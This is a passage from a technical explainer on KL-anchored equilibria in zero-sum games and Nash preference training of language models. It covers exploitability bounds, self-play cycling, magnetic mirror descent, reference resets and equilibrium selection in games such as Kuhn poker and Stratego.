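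Exploitability also doesn't fall steadily as the anchor weakens. The reference's own exploitability is 0.350, and at τ = 1 the anchored policy's is 0.354. With a strong anchor, the policy first moves slightly away from B, which loses to A, and towards C, which beats A. But B is the only response that beats C, so an opponent who always submits C does slightly better than against the reference. The effect is tiny here, but it means a little training against an anchor can leave a policy easier to exploit than the model it started from.

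### Upper bounds, and why they are weak for long text

The log-probability of a response is never positive and a KL divergence is never negative. Dropping both from the identity leaves a bound that depends only on the reference:

gain from deviating to y ≤ τ log[1/μ(y)]

A response that the reference often produces can't gain much. If the reference gives a response 10% probability, that response can gain at most 2.3τ. In the example, this limits exploitability to at most 0.23 for τ = 0.1, where the true figure is 0.10. At τ = 0.5 the bound is 1.15, which is useless because no gain can exceed 0.5, since no response can win more than 100% of the time.

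Jacob and colleagues proved a similar result for piKL, their anchored search algorithm. In two-player zero-sum games, piKL's average policies approach an anchored equilibrium, where neither player can gain more than τβ in the original payoffs by deviating. Here β is the largest value of log[1/μ(a)] over all of a player's actions. Deviating can't raise a player's anchored payoff, so any gain in the original payoff must be offset by an increase in the penalty, which is at most τβ.

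Their β depends on the least likely action in the game, while the bound above depends only on the response a player would want to switch to. The difference matters when the reference gives many terrible actions almost no probability, because these actions make β enormous even though no opponent would use them.

The theorem is informative for small games. Jacob and colleagues illustrate it with Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three fields and tries to win the most fields. There are 66 ways to divide the coins, so β is log 66, or about 4.2, with a uniform reference. In their plot, exploitability rises with the anchor strength.

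The bound on exploitability gets looser as games get longer. *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2023) bounds the exploitability of a KL-anchored equilibrium by τT log(1/ε), where T is the maximum number of moves and the reference gives every action a probability of at least ε. For entropy regularization, *Convex Markov Games* (2024) gives a bound of τ times the logarithm of the number of state–action pairs, plus a term for stopping short of the equilibrium. For text, this bound also grows in proportion to length, because a state is everything written so far and the number of possible states grows exponentially with length.

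A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the reference gives each token of a 300-token response a probability of 37% on average, which is one nat per token. Then log[1/μ(y)] is 300. Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 in their summarisation experiments and settled on 0.008. At 0.008, the bound is 2.4, nearly five times the largest possible gain. A bound of 0.05 would require a τ of about 0.00017.

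The true exploitability may still be small. The bound is loose because it drops log π(y), and for long text that term is usually about as large as the one it keeps. A 300-token response is improbable under any policy that varies its wording, trained or not. The identity depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, which can be modest even when both are extremely small.

Grouping responses recovers some of what the bound loses. Take all the responses that would gain at least g against π, and call this set S. By the identity, π gives each of them at least exp(g/τ) times its probability under the reference. Their total probability under π can't exceed one, so

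μ(S) ≤ exp(−g/τ)

The bound does not depend on response length. At τ = 0.008, fewer than one in 500 responses sampled from the reference model would beat the trained policy at least 55% of the time, and fewer than one in 250,000 would beat it at least 60% of the time. Much better responses may exist, but the reference model hardly ever generates them.

### What the anchored policy does guarantee

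Exploitability considers the worst opponent. The identity also gives the exact result against any other opponent π′. Averaging it over responses drawn from π′ and rearranging gives

P(π ≻ π′) = 1/2 + τ KL(π‖μ) − τ KL(π′‖μ) + τ KL(π′‖π)

The last term is never negative, so

P(π ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ KL(π‖μ) − τ KL(π′‖μ)

Munos and colleagues use this inequality to prove that their algorithm converges. The inequality drops the term τ KL(π′‖π), which is how much anchored payoff a player loses by playing π′ instead of the best policy, π. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) uses the same quantity in the one-player case.

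The anchored policy therefore wins at least half the time against any policy that is at least as close to the reference as it is. An opponent further away can win more than half the time, but its win probability can exceed 50% by at most τ for each extra nat of distance. At τ = 0.008, an opponent that wins 55% of the time must be at least 6.25 nats further from the reference than the anchored policy is.

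People often improve on a model without training it by drawing many responses and keeping the best. Suppose an opponent draws 1,000 responses from the reference and submits the one that does best against the anchored policy π. The opponent submits any given response at most 1,000 times as often as the reference does, so its KL divergence from the reference is at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. At τ = 0.008, it beats π at most 55.5% of the time.

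When the opponent is the reference itself, the exact formula becomes

P(π ≻ μ) = 1/2 + τ [KL(π‖μ) + KL(μ‖π)]

In rock, paper, scissors at τ = 0.5, the anchored policy beats the reference 55% of the time. Developers could also use the equation to test whether a trained language model has converged, since they can estimate every term in it. If a model trained at τ = 0.008 beats its reference 80% of the time, the two divergences should add up to 37.5 nats. A clearly different total would mean training had not reached the anchored equilibrium.

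(The win rates in all these results are those of the preference model used in training, which may differ from people's real preferences. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves that the anchored equilibrium of an estimated game stays close to the true one when the errors in the estimated payoffs are small.)

How useful the guarantee is depends on which opponents matter. In the example at τ = 0.5, the policy is 0.05 nats from the reference, so few opponents are closer. The policy that always submits C is 2.3 nats away and wins 83% of the time. Distance doesn't measure quality, so an excellent answer that the reference rarely writes counts as a distant opponent, and the guarantee offers little protection against it.

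### When the reference is already hard to beat

A different bound starts from the reference's own exploitability, ε. No policy beats the reference by more than ε, and that includes the anchored one, so the last equation gives

τ [KL(π‖μ) + KL(μ‖π)] ≤ ε

If the reference is hard to beat, the anchored policy stays close to it. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. Replacing μ with π changes an opponent's win rate by at most d. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that each of the two divergences is at least 2d², so d is at most ½√(ε/τ), and

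exploitability of π ≤ ε + ½√(ε/τ)

Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) prove a bound of this type for two-player zero-sum games in general in *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*: ε + R√(4ε/τ), where R measures the size of the payoffs. They wanted to keep training a policy during a game, on the situation it faces, without making it much easier to exploit. Their fixed reference is the policy as it stood before the game. The bound covers training on the whole game. They note that training on only part of the game can raise exploitability in the full game by more.

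Neither version contains log(1/μ), so neither depends on response length. Both also get tighter as the anchor gets stronger, while the earlier bounds get looser. With ε = 0.01, the bound for preference games is 0.17 at τ = 0.1 and 0.06 at τ = 1. If ε is zero, the policy doesn't move.

This helps when developers want to refine an already strong policy, but much less with a language model that has had no preference training. If some response beats the reference 80% of the time, ε is at least 0.3, and the bound drops below 0.5 only when τ is above about 1.9, more than 200 times the value Munos and colleagues chose.

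### Responses the reference never gives

All of this assumes the reference gives some probability to every response that matters. Horwitz and colleagues build the assumption into their definition of the game. Without it, weakening the anchor may not bring the policy any closer to Nash.

Suppose the reference in rock, paper, scissors gives A 80%, B 20% and C nothing. The policy then never plays C, whatever the value of τ. That leaves A and B, and A always beats B. The formula gives the odds of A against B as

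a/b = 4 exp[1/(2τ)]

which grows without limit as τ shrinks. An opponent who can play C gains (a − b)/2:

| Anchor strength τ | A | B | Gain from playing C |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 91.6% | 8.4% | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.50 |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |

Here, as the anchor weakens, the policy becomes more exploitable until it loses every time. It approaches a Nash equilibrium of the smaller game in which no player can play C. The earlier results still hold, because log[1/μ(C)] and the opponent's distance from the reference are both infinite.

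When a program shortlists actions before it searches, every action left off the list gets a probability of exactly zero. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues let piKL choose among at most 30 likely actions per player, sampled from the imitation policy, so changing τ can't make it play an excluded action on that turn.

Language models normally give every token a nonzero probability, so in principle a weak enough anchor allows any response. In practice, a very small reference probability can have nearly the same effect as zero. Kang points out that when rewards are bounded, a KL-anchored policy can change a response's probability only by a limited factor. In a preference game, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that factor is at most exp(1/τ), or about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. If the reference model gives a response one time in a billion, the anchored policy gives it less than once in 45,000, even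 if people always prefer it.

If the reference model in the last example gives C that one-in-a-billion chance, exploitability eventually vanishes as τ falls, but first it climbs to nearly 0.5, as it did when C was impossible. While the policy almost always plays A, C's payoff is 0.5 higher than A's, so the policy multiplies the reference model's odds of C against A by exp[1/(2τ)]. That factor reaches a billion only when τ falls to about 0.024.

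## Why do learning algorithms need an anchor, and can its bias be removed?

An anchor can leave a policy exploitable, but setting τ to zero and training on payoffs alone often fails in a zero-sum game. This works with one player, but the usual learning rules often don't converge in self-play, where a policy trains against a copy of itself or another learner. An anchor makes them converge, though to a point slightly away from the game's equilibrium. Researchers have since found ways to remove this error while keeping the stability.

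### Why self-play goes in circles

In matching pennies, let x be the probability that player 1 shows heads and y the probability that player 2 does. Heads pays player 1 more than tails by 4y − 2, and pays player 2 more than tails by 2 − 4x. Suppose each player changes its log-odds of heads at a rate equal to this advantage:

d/dt log[x/(1 − x)] = 4y − 2

d/dt log[y/(1 − y)] = 2 − 4x

If x starts at 70% and y at 50%, player 2 profits from tails, so y falls. Once y is below half, tails is better for player 1 too, so x falls. When x drops below half, player 2 turns back towards heads, and player 1 follows. The pair (x, y) passes through (50%, 30%), (30%, 50%) and (50%, 70%), then returns to (70%, 50%).

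The players' policies move in a loop around the equilibrium and never get closer to it. As the players learn, the KL divergence of a fair coin from player 1's policy changes at the rate (2x − 1)(2y − 1). The divergence from player 2's policy changes at the negative of that rate, so the sum of the two divergences stays constant. At every point on the loop, an opponent could gain at least 0.28 per round against one of the two players.

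The average over a loop is still exactly the equilibrium. Player 1's log-odds end the loop where they started, so 4y − 2 must average zero and y must average 50%. By the same argument, x also averages 50%.

Because real algorithms take steps of finite size, the players spiral outwards rather than staying on the loop. In a plot of the two players' log-odds, the loop is a convex curve and each step follows its tangent, so each step lands slightly outside the loop.

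Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that this behaviour is general. They studied a broad family of learning rules in zero-sum games that have a Nash equilibrium in which every action has some probability. Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The result also covers networks of players who each play zero-sum games with their neighbours. (The word "regularized" in the title can mislead. These rules use a regularizer to turn accumulated payoffs into a policy, but they leave the payoffs themselves unchanged.)

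### Why not use the average policy?

Since the average converges, one could train without an anchor and use the average at the end. This is standard practice for small games. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the classic algorithm for poker, relies on it.

Averaging policies is awkward with large neural networks because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't generally average their policies. Playing the true average means storing many versions of the network and picking one at random for each game. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, consider this to require too much storage and computation to be practical for language models. Neural fictitious self-play instead trains a second network to imitate the average. According to Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020), in *From Poincaré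 Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games*, that method kept two data sets 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game.

Approximating the true average can still help in practice. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, kept a running average of their network's parameters, weighted towards recent ones. The averaged network consistently played better than the latest version. This method needs only one extra copy of the network, but it lacks the true average's guarantee.

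The alternative is last-iterate convergence, where the policy at the end of training is itself close to the equilibrium.

### How the penalty turns the cycle into a spiral

An anchor changes the value of action a from q(a) to q(a) − τ log[π(a)/μ(a)], where π is the player's policy, μ is the reference and τ is the strength of the anchor. The more a player favours an action relative to the reference, the less that action is worth, which damps the cycling of the players' policies.

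Let D be the KL divergence of the anchored equilibrium π\* from the current policy π, summed over both players. In a zero-sum game, the payoff terms cancel just as they did in the proof that the anchored equilibrium is unique, and what remains is

dD/dt = −τ × [KL(π\*‖π) + KL(π‖π\*), summed over both players]

The right side is at most −τD, so D shrinks at least as fast as exp(−τt). The players' strategies now spiral inwards. Perolat and colleagues proved exponential convergence for games with many moves and hidden information as well.

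With a stronger anchor, play spirals in faster, but its end point is more distorted. A lopsided version of matching pennies shows the distortion. Player 1 gets 10 instead of 1 if both players choose their second action, and at the Nash equilibrium both choose their first action 85% of the time. With a uniform reference and an anchor strength of τ = 0.5, solving the anchored equations gives 76% for player 1 and 89% for player 2. At τ = 10, the figures are 43% and 63%.

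Some "optimistic" gradient methods also avoid cycling and converge in the last iterate without an anchor. However, *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) points out that the proof for one of the best-known methods requires the algorithm to adjust the action probabilities directly and project them back so that they sum to one. This is intractable for a neural network.

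### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota and colleagues built an algorithm around this idea, which they call magnetic mirror descent. At each step, a player picks the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a)q_t(a) − τ KL(π‖μ) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_t)

where π_t is its current policy, q_t(a) is the payoff of action a against the opponent's current policy, and η is the step size. The payoff term favours better actions. The penalty with strength τ pulls the policy towards the reference, or magnet. The last term pulls it towards where it already is, which limits how far it moves in one step.

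The solution is easiest to read in logarithms. Up to a constant,

log π_{t+1}(a) = (1 − s) log π_t(a) + s {log μ(a) + q_t(a)/τ}, with s = ητ/(1 + ητ)

The part in braces is the best anchored reply to the opponent's current policy, so each step moves a fraction s of the way from the current policy to that reply. Moving all the way would overshoot when the anchor is weak, because the opponent's policy is changing too.

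Of the two pulls, only the magnet affects where the policy ends up. When the policy stops moving, π equals π_t and the last term exerts no pull, so the step size affects how quickly the policy gets there. The magnet still pulls unless the policy is back at the reference, so the players settle at the anchored equilibrium.

Sokota and colleagues prove that if the step size η is at most τ/L², where L is the size of the largest payoff, the divergence from this equilibrium falls by a factor of at least 1 + ητ per step. Since the largest permitted step is proportional to τ, the guaranteed progress per step is proportional to τ². *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) proves a similar bound for mirror descent in the anchored preference game. By its formula, the divergence is guaranteed to halve within 18 steps at τ = 0.1, but only within about 2,700 steps at τ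 = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used for summarisation.

In experiments, magnetic mirror descent converged exponentially in four matrix games taken from Diplomacy and in small versions of poker and Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves. It also converged when the players applied the update separately at each decision, using ordinary estimates of each action's value. This version extends most easily to neural networks, though the theorem doesn't cover it.

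With a fixed uniform magnet, then, the players reach only a quantal response equilibrium, which is usually still exploitable.

### Weakening the anchor over time

One remedy is to anneal the anchor by lowering τ during training. The bounds on exploitability in small games are proportional to τ, so they go to zero with it. But lowering τ also slows convergence: under the guarantee above, halving it quadruples the number of steps needed to reach the new equilibrium. If τ falls too fast, the policy lags behind the equilibrium and may start to cycle again.

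Perolat and colleagues tried this on Leduc poker, a simplified game with 936 decision situations. They lowered τ exponentially from 1 to various final values. The best final value was 0.05, where the two players' exploitabilities added up to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for neural fictitious self-play. Training could diverge when the final value was low.

Sokota and colleagues lowered τ and the step size together, and the results were competitive with CFR or better without averaging, though CFR+, an improved version of CFR, still did best. They also trained neural networks on 3×3 Dark Hex and on Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players can't see each other's marks. Exploitability is hard to compute in games this large, so they trained an opponent for 10 million steps to beat each finished policy. The opponents gained about 0.20 against their policy in Dark Hex and 0.15 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, less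 than against the two rival methods. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reproduced both figures closely, at 0.20 and 0.14. The true exploitability may be higher, since a trained opponent can miss weaknesses.

Another approach is to choose a tiny τ from the start and use an algorithm that slows down less as τ shrinks. Extragradient preference optimization (Zhou and colleagues) takes a trial step, evaluates the payoffs there, then goes back and takes the real step using those payoffs. Each player thus responds to where the opponent is heading. The guaranteed progress per step is then proportional to τ instead of τ². At τ = 0.008, the divergence halves about every 260 steps, although each step requires two updates. If the payoff estimates are noisy, the policy converges only to within an error that grows as τ shrinks.

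Zhou and colleagues also prove that the method gets within ε of an exact Nash equilibrium in roughly 1/ε steps if the reference is uniform over n possible responses and τ = ε/(4 log n). This is practical for small games, but for 300-token texts with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, τ would be about 0.000007 and the uniform reference would write gibberish.

Their language-model experiment therefore used an ordinary fine-tuned model as its reference, so it tested how well the method finds the anchored equilibrium. They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on prompts about safety. The best versions beat the reference 77% of the time, compared with 55–73% for five other methods. The same preference model supplied the training signal and judged the answers, so the result shows better optimisation of that model's preferences, which need not mean better answers.

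### Resetting the reference

The other remedy keeps τ fixed and changes the reference. The algorithm trains the policy until it is close to the anchored equilibrium, makes that policy the new reference, and trains again. This is a version of the proximal-point method, an old optimisation technique that replaces a hard problem with a series of easier ones, each with a penalty for moving away from the previous solution.

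For preference games, the exact win-rate formula from the previous section gives a short proof that every round helps. Let π_k be the policy after round k, so that π_{k−1} is the reference in that round, and let ν be a Nash policy. No policy beats ν more than half the time, so π_k wins at most half its comparisons with ν. Putting this into the formula gives

KL(ν‖π_k) ≤ KL(ν‖π_{k−1}) − KL(π_k‖π_{k−1})

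Each round brings the policy closer to ν by at least as much as the policy moved. The process can stop only when the policy doesn't move, which means the anchored equilibrium equals its reference. This happens only if the reference is already a Nash equilibrium. The argument holds for any τ, but a stronger anchor requires more rounds, each easier to solve.

Perolat and colleagues proved an inequality of this kind for a broad class of games that includes two-player zero-sum games with hidden information. Their proof of convergence assumes that every Nash equilibrium gives every action positive probability, but they conjecture that this assumption isn't necessary. Both results assume that each round reaches its equilibrium exactly.

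A later paper, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, calls the method regularized Nash dynamics and illustrates it with matching pennies. Both players start with references that show heads 99.9% of the time, and τ is 0.2. The first round below is theirs, and solving the same equations again gives the others:

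| | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 90% | 26% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |
| After round 4 | 50% | 50% |

With a fixed reference, training would end after the first round, and an opponent could gain 0.79 per game against player 1.

In the 2020 paper's Leduc poker experiments, which reset the reference every 75,000 steps, training converged even with very large values of τ. This makes τ much easier to choose than with annealing, where the final value has to be small enough to reduce the bias but large enough to keep training stable.

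### Stratego and other games with hidden information

The best-known use of resets is DeepNash, the Stratego program that Perolat and colleagues built at DeepMind. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the roughly 10^66 possible arrangements are too many for a program to reason through. DeepNash learned from self-play, without human games or search. After a fixed number of training steps, it took its current policy as the new reference and blended the old penalty into the new one to avoid a sudden change.

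DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon platform, which placed it third on the site's all-time list. It also beat earlier programs more than 97% of the time. Measuring its exploitability was computationally infeasible, so the evidence for its strength is its record against real opponents, which is weaker evidence than low exploitability would be. The trained policy occasionally blundered because its network gave every action a nonzero probability. The developers removed these blunders by setting the probability of very unlikely actions to zero.

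Stronger programs have since appeared. Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), beat the most decorated human Stratego player by a large margin. It combines self-play with search during the game and used orders of magnitude less computation and data than earlier efforts. In the strategy game Generals.io, an agent built by Straka and colleagues beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18 after a week of training on four GPUs. Straka and colleagues describe their method as plain policy-gradient self-play with a reward based only on winning or losing. A program can evidently become superhuman without a proof that its training converges to a Nash equilibrium.

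Holeček and Lisý chose regularized Nash dynamics as the main method for NashDreamer, which learns a simulator of a game and then trains inside it. They did so partly because, unlike magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet, the method provably reaches a Nash equilibrium. Across five small games, NashDreamer needed fewer real plays to learn than methods without a simulator, mainly early in training.

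### What happens to the tie to the original model

Resets remove the bias by gradually removing the original reference's influence. With one player and a fixed reward r, the first round gives π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(r(y)/τ). The second multiplies this by exp(r(y)/τ) again, and after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(k r(y)/τ)

This is the same policy that a single round with an anchor of strength τ/k would give. For example, ten rounds at τ = 1 have the same result as one round at τ = 0.1.

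In a game, the payoffs change from round to round as the opponent changes, but they add up in the same way. The log-odds after k rounds are the original reference's log-odds plus all the payoff differences so far, divided by τ. If the game has only one Nash equilibrium, every starting reference that gives each action some probability leads to it, and nothing in the final policy reveals which one the developers used. (With several equilibria, the starting point can still affect which one the policy reaches.)

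Updating the anchor each round also removes the limits that a fixed anchor places on the policy. With a fixed anchor at τ = 0.1, a response that the reference gives one time in a billion stays rare, as the previous section showed. Three rounds of updating can multiply its odds by up to about 10^13, enough to make it common. This helps if people prefer the response, but if the preference model overrates it, the error accumulates over the rounds in the same way. Only responses with zero probability under the original reference remain excluded.

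### Resets for language models

Wang and colleagues' magnetic preference optimization applies resets to the preference game. They argue that an anchored equilibrium does not reflect people's true preferences, and they prove that the sequence of anchored equilibria converges to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. They give a similar result for a practical version, which replaces both the reference and the opponent with the current model after a set number of steps.

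In their main experiment, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for three rounds on prompts designed to test safety. A separate model scored how harmful the responses were, with lower scores for safer responses. On one set of prompts, the average fell from 6.4 before training to −3.8, −9.0 and −11.4 after successive rounds. GPT-4o, as judge, chose the trained model over the original in 52%, 70% and 80% of comparisons. General ability hardly changed in a separate experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whose average on six benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0 over four rounds.

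Wang and colleagues also trained a version with a fixed reference, and it did clearly worse. They take this to confirm that a fixed reference leads only to the equilibrium of the anchored game. But resets also weaken the overall anchor, as the formula with τ/k shows, so the version with resets could move further from the original model. A fixed reference with a smaller τ might have closed some of the gap.

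Tiapkin and colleagues keep the penalty for moving away from the original reference and, for stability, add a second penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy. In their theory for neural networks, simple self-play is guaranteed to converge only if the anchor is strong enough, and in their experiments training with a weak anchor did not always improve steadily. The second penalty makes the total anchor strong in each round, so the round is easier to solve. This penalty vanishes once the policy stops changing, like the last term in magnetic mirror descent, so the method converges to the anchored equilibrium for the original reference and τ. They accept the remaining bias because they want the model to stay close to its reference.

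The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a running average of the model's parameters as the moving reference. In a test on a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, judged by a larger Gemma model not used in training, Nash Prox beat the starting model 94% of the time. It also won 56% of comparisons with Online IPO, which differs mainly in lacking the moving reference. The moving reference therefore seems to improve training even when the fixed anchor's bias remains.

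## When several equilibria exist, which one does the reference select?

Weakening the anchor or resetting the reference removes the anchor's bias, but many games have more than one Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's payoff is the same at every equilibrium, so the payoffs can't determine which one a training run reaches, but the reference can. In matrix games, where each player makes a single choice without seeing the other's, there is a short proof that a fixed reference leads to the equilibrium closest to it as the anchor weakens.

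### The bluffing family in Kuhn poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, Kuhn solved a game with three cards: jack, queen and king. Two players each put in one chip and receive one card. The first player bets another chip or passes. After a bet, the second player either calls by matching it or folds and loses. After a pass, the second player can bet, and the first player then calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

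The first player has a range of equilibrium policies, which differ in the probability α of bluffing by opening with a bet when holding a jack. α can take any value from 0 to 1/3, as long as the first player opens with a bet with probability 3α when holding a king and calls with probability α + 1/3 when holding a queen. These proportions make the second player indifferent between calling and folding with a queen, and between bluffing and passing with a jack. The second player has only one equilibrium policy. For every α in this range, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

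At α = 0, the first player never opens with a bet. At α = 1/3, it always bets with a king and bluffs with a jack a third of the time. Every value in between also gives an equilibrium, because the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game form a convex set, so any mixture of two equilibrium policies is also an equilibrium policy.

Kuhn's game has this range of equilibria only because the bet equals the ante. If the bet is slightly smaller, there is only one equilibrium, in which the first player always bets its kings and bluffs with nearly a third of its jacks. If the bet is slightly larger, the first player never opens with a bet. Kuhn remarks that games with unique solutions are dense among all games, so a tiny change in payoffs can leave only one equilibrium.

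Duplicate actions are a less accidental source of multiple equilibria. If people always like two wordings of an answer equally, a language model can divide probability between them in any way without changing its win rate. Because the two wordings have equal payoffs, the odds formula implies that the anchored model keeps the reference's odds between them for every τ.

### A fixed reference selects the closest equilibrium

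Let u(x, y) be player 1's payoff in a matrix game when the players use policies x and y, so player 2 gets −u(x, y). As *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) sets out for uniform references, the anchored game is a min–max problem in a single function. With general references μ₁ and μ₂, the function is

f(x, y) = u(x, y) − τ KL(x‖μ₁) + τ KL(y‖μ₂)

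Player 1 wants f to be high and player 2 wants it to be low. Let (x_τ, y_τ) be the anchored equilibrium and (x′, y′) any Nash equilibrium of the original game. Neither player gains by leaving the anchored equilibrium, so

f(x′, y_τ) ≤ f(x_τ, y_τ) ≤ f(x_τ, y′)

Neither gains by leaving the Nash equilibrium in the original payoffs, so

u(x_τ, y′) ≤ u(x′, y′) ≤ u(x′, y_τ)

Writing out the two ends of the first line gives

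u(x′, y_τ) − τ KL(x′‖μ₁) + τ KL(y_τ‖μ₂) ≤ u(x_τ, y′) − τ KL(x_τ‖μ₁) + τ KL(y′‖μ₂)

By the second line, the payoff on the left is at least as large as the payoff on the right. Dropping both therefore preserves the inequality, and dividing by τ leaves

KL(x_τ‖μ₁) + KL(y_τ‖μ₂) ≤ KL(x′‖μ₁) + KL(y′‖μ₂)

At every anchor strength, then, the anchored pair is at least as close to the references as any Nash pair.

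If the references give every action some probability, then as τ falls to zero the anchored policies can only approach Nash policies, and the inequality still holds in the limit. The limit is therefore a Nash pair at least as close to the references as any other. There is only one such pair, because the set of equilibria is convex, so a mixture of two equally close pairs would also be an equilibrium and would be closer than either.

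This limit is the Nash equilibrium with the smallest KL divergence from the references, called their information projection onto the set of Nash equilibria. In a zero-sum game, any equilibrium policy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium policy of the other, so each player's policy approaches the projection of its own reference, whatever the opponent's reference is. With a uniform reference, minimizing KL divergence maximizes entropy, so the limit is the most random equilibrium.

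For an example, give player 1 in matching pennies a third option, to sit out, which pays both players nothing. At equilibrium, player 2 shows heads half the time, and player 1 shows heads and tails equally often but can sit out as much as it likes. Suppose player 1's reference is 80% heads, 5% tails and 15% sitting out, and player 2's is uniform. Solving the anchored equations gives player 1's policy:

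| Anchor strength τ | Heads | Tails | Sits out |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 80.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 1 | 67.4% | 11.6% | 21.0% |
| 0.1 | 37.1% | 35.7% | 27.3% |
| approaching 0 | 36.4% | 36.4% | 27.3% |

The reference's preference for heads over tails disappears, because an opponent could exploit it. The reference still determines how often player 1 sits out, though that frequency isn't simply the reference's 15%. With a uniform reference, player 1 would play heads, play tails and sit out a third of the time each.

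Resetting the reference selects the same equilibrium in this game. If heads has an expected payoff of d, tails has −d and sitting out has zero, so the anchored policy multiplies the reference's probability of heads by some factor, divides that of tails by the same factor, and then rescales all three. The product of the heads and tails probabilities, divided by the square of the probability of sitting out, therefore stays the same after any number of resets. The projection is the only equilibrium with the same value of this ratio as the original reference.

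The proof carries over to sequential games if each player's penalty depends only on its own policy. But algorithms usually apply the penalty at each decision that play reaches, so a player can also change its opponent's penalty by changing how often the game reaches the opponent's decisions. This adds terms to the inequality, which then no longer shows that the limit is the closest equilibrium.

### Tests with a uniform reference

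*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) compared the equilibria that six algorithms reach in five matrix games and Kuhn poker. The full set of equilibria is known for all six games. All the computations used exact payoffs, with no sampling or neural networks. One of the algorithms was regularized Nash dynamics, the method with resets, which started from a uniform reference.

In one matrix game, player 1's three actions have payoffs of 3, −1 and 1/3 against player 2's first action, and −1, 1 and 1/3 against the second. The third action is safe because it earns the game's value whatever player 2 does. At equilibrium, player 1 plays the second action twice as often as the first and can play the safe action with any probability. Among these equilibria, entropy is highest when the first action has a probability of 21.8% and the safe action about 35%. Regularized Nash dynamics reached exactly this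 point. CFR+, which averages its policies over time, gave the first action 27.5% and the safe action about 17%. Training CFR+ for longer made it less exploitable but moved it further from maximum entropy.

Leal then generated 180 random games, each with a two-by-two core and one to three safe actions. Both algorithms converged in 162 of them. In all 162, regularized Nash dynamics found the maximum-entropy equilibrium, typically to within 0.0002 in the measured probabilities. CFR+ ended at lower entropy in 94% of the 162, and the average difference was 0.12 nats. An argument like the constant-ratio one covers every game of this form, so theory predicts that regularized Nash dynamics will find the maximum-entropy equilibrium. The experiment does show that two algorithms can both find a Nash equilibrium but reliably find different ones.

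In Kuhn poker, the only sequential game in the study, the match with maximum entropy was inexact. Regularized Nash dynamics bluffed with probability 0.180, while entropy is highest at 0.201. Leal (2026) examined this gap in *The Curvature Shadow*. Entropy changes so little near its peak that the policy at 0.180 has 99.7% of the maximum. When Leal lowered the anchor strength from 0.8 to 0.18, the gap shrank from 0.022 to 0.012, and each resulting policy was an exact equilibrium. At 0.10 the dynamics began to cycle.

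Leal concludes that the gap would vanish at zero anchor strength, and the trend supports this. The paper relies heavily on a formula relating the gap to the lost entropy. The formula fits almost perfectly, but it describes any point near the top of a smooth curve, so it would fit just as well if the dynamics were approaching the wrong point. The right target is also unclear. Maximum entropy is at 0.201 if all decisions are weighted equally, but the equilibrium closest to uniform play is at 0.216 if decisions are weighted by how often play reaches them, as in Leal's third study. As Leal says, the projection rule is still a conjecture for games like Kuhn poker with resets.

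In the first study, magnetic mirror descent with a weak anchor to a fixed uniform reference failed to converge in four of the six games. Sokota and colleagues' convergence guarantee requires smaller steps when the anchor is weaker, and Leal did not tune the settings to each game. The step size probably caused these failures, at least in the matrix games. They don't contradict the selection proof, which concerns the anchored equilibrium itself, not whether an algorithm finds it.

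### Choosing an equilibrium through the reference

If the reference determines the equilibrium, developers could use it to pick one. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) tested this on Kuhn poker and four matrix games. Leal set the reference to each of nine target equilibria per game and ran training from 20 random seeds for each target. The measured probability ended within 0.002 of the target on average with a fixed reference, and within 0.007 with resets. The median exploitability with resets was below 0.0001.

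A fixed reference that is already a Nash equilibrium is almost guaranteed to be the one selected, because it is its own anchored equilibrium and the algorithm only has to copy it. This selection also persisted through resets, which is more informative because resets could have let the policy drift back towards maximum entropy. In Kuhn poker, with references that bluffed 3% and 30% of the time, the final policies' bluffing rates still differed by 25 percentage points when resets came every ten steps.

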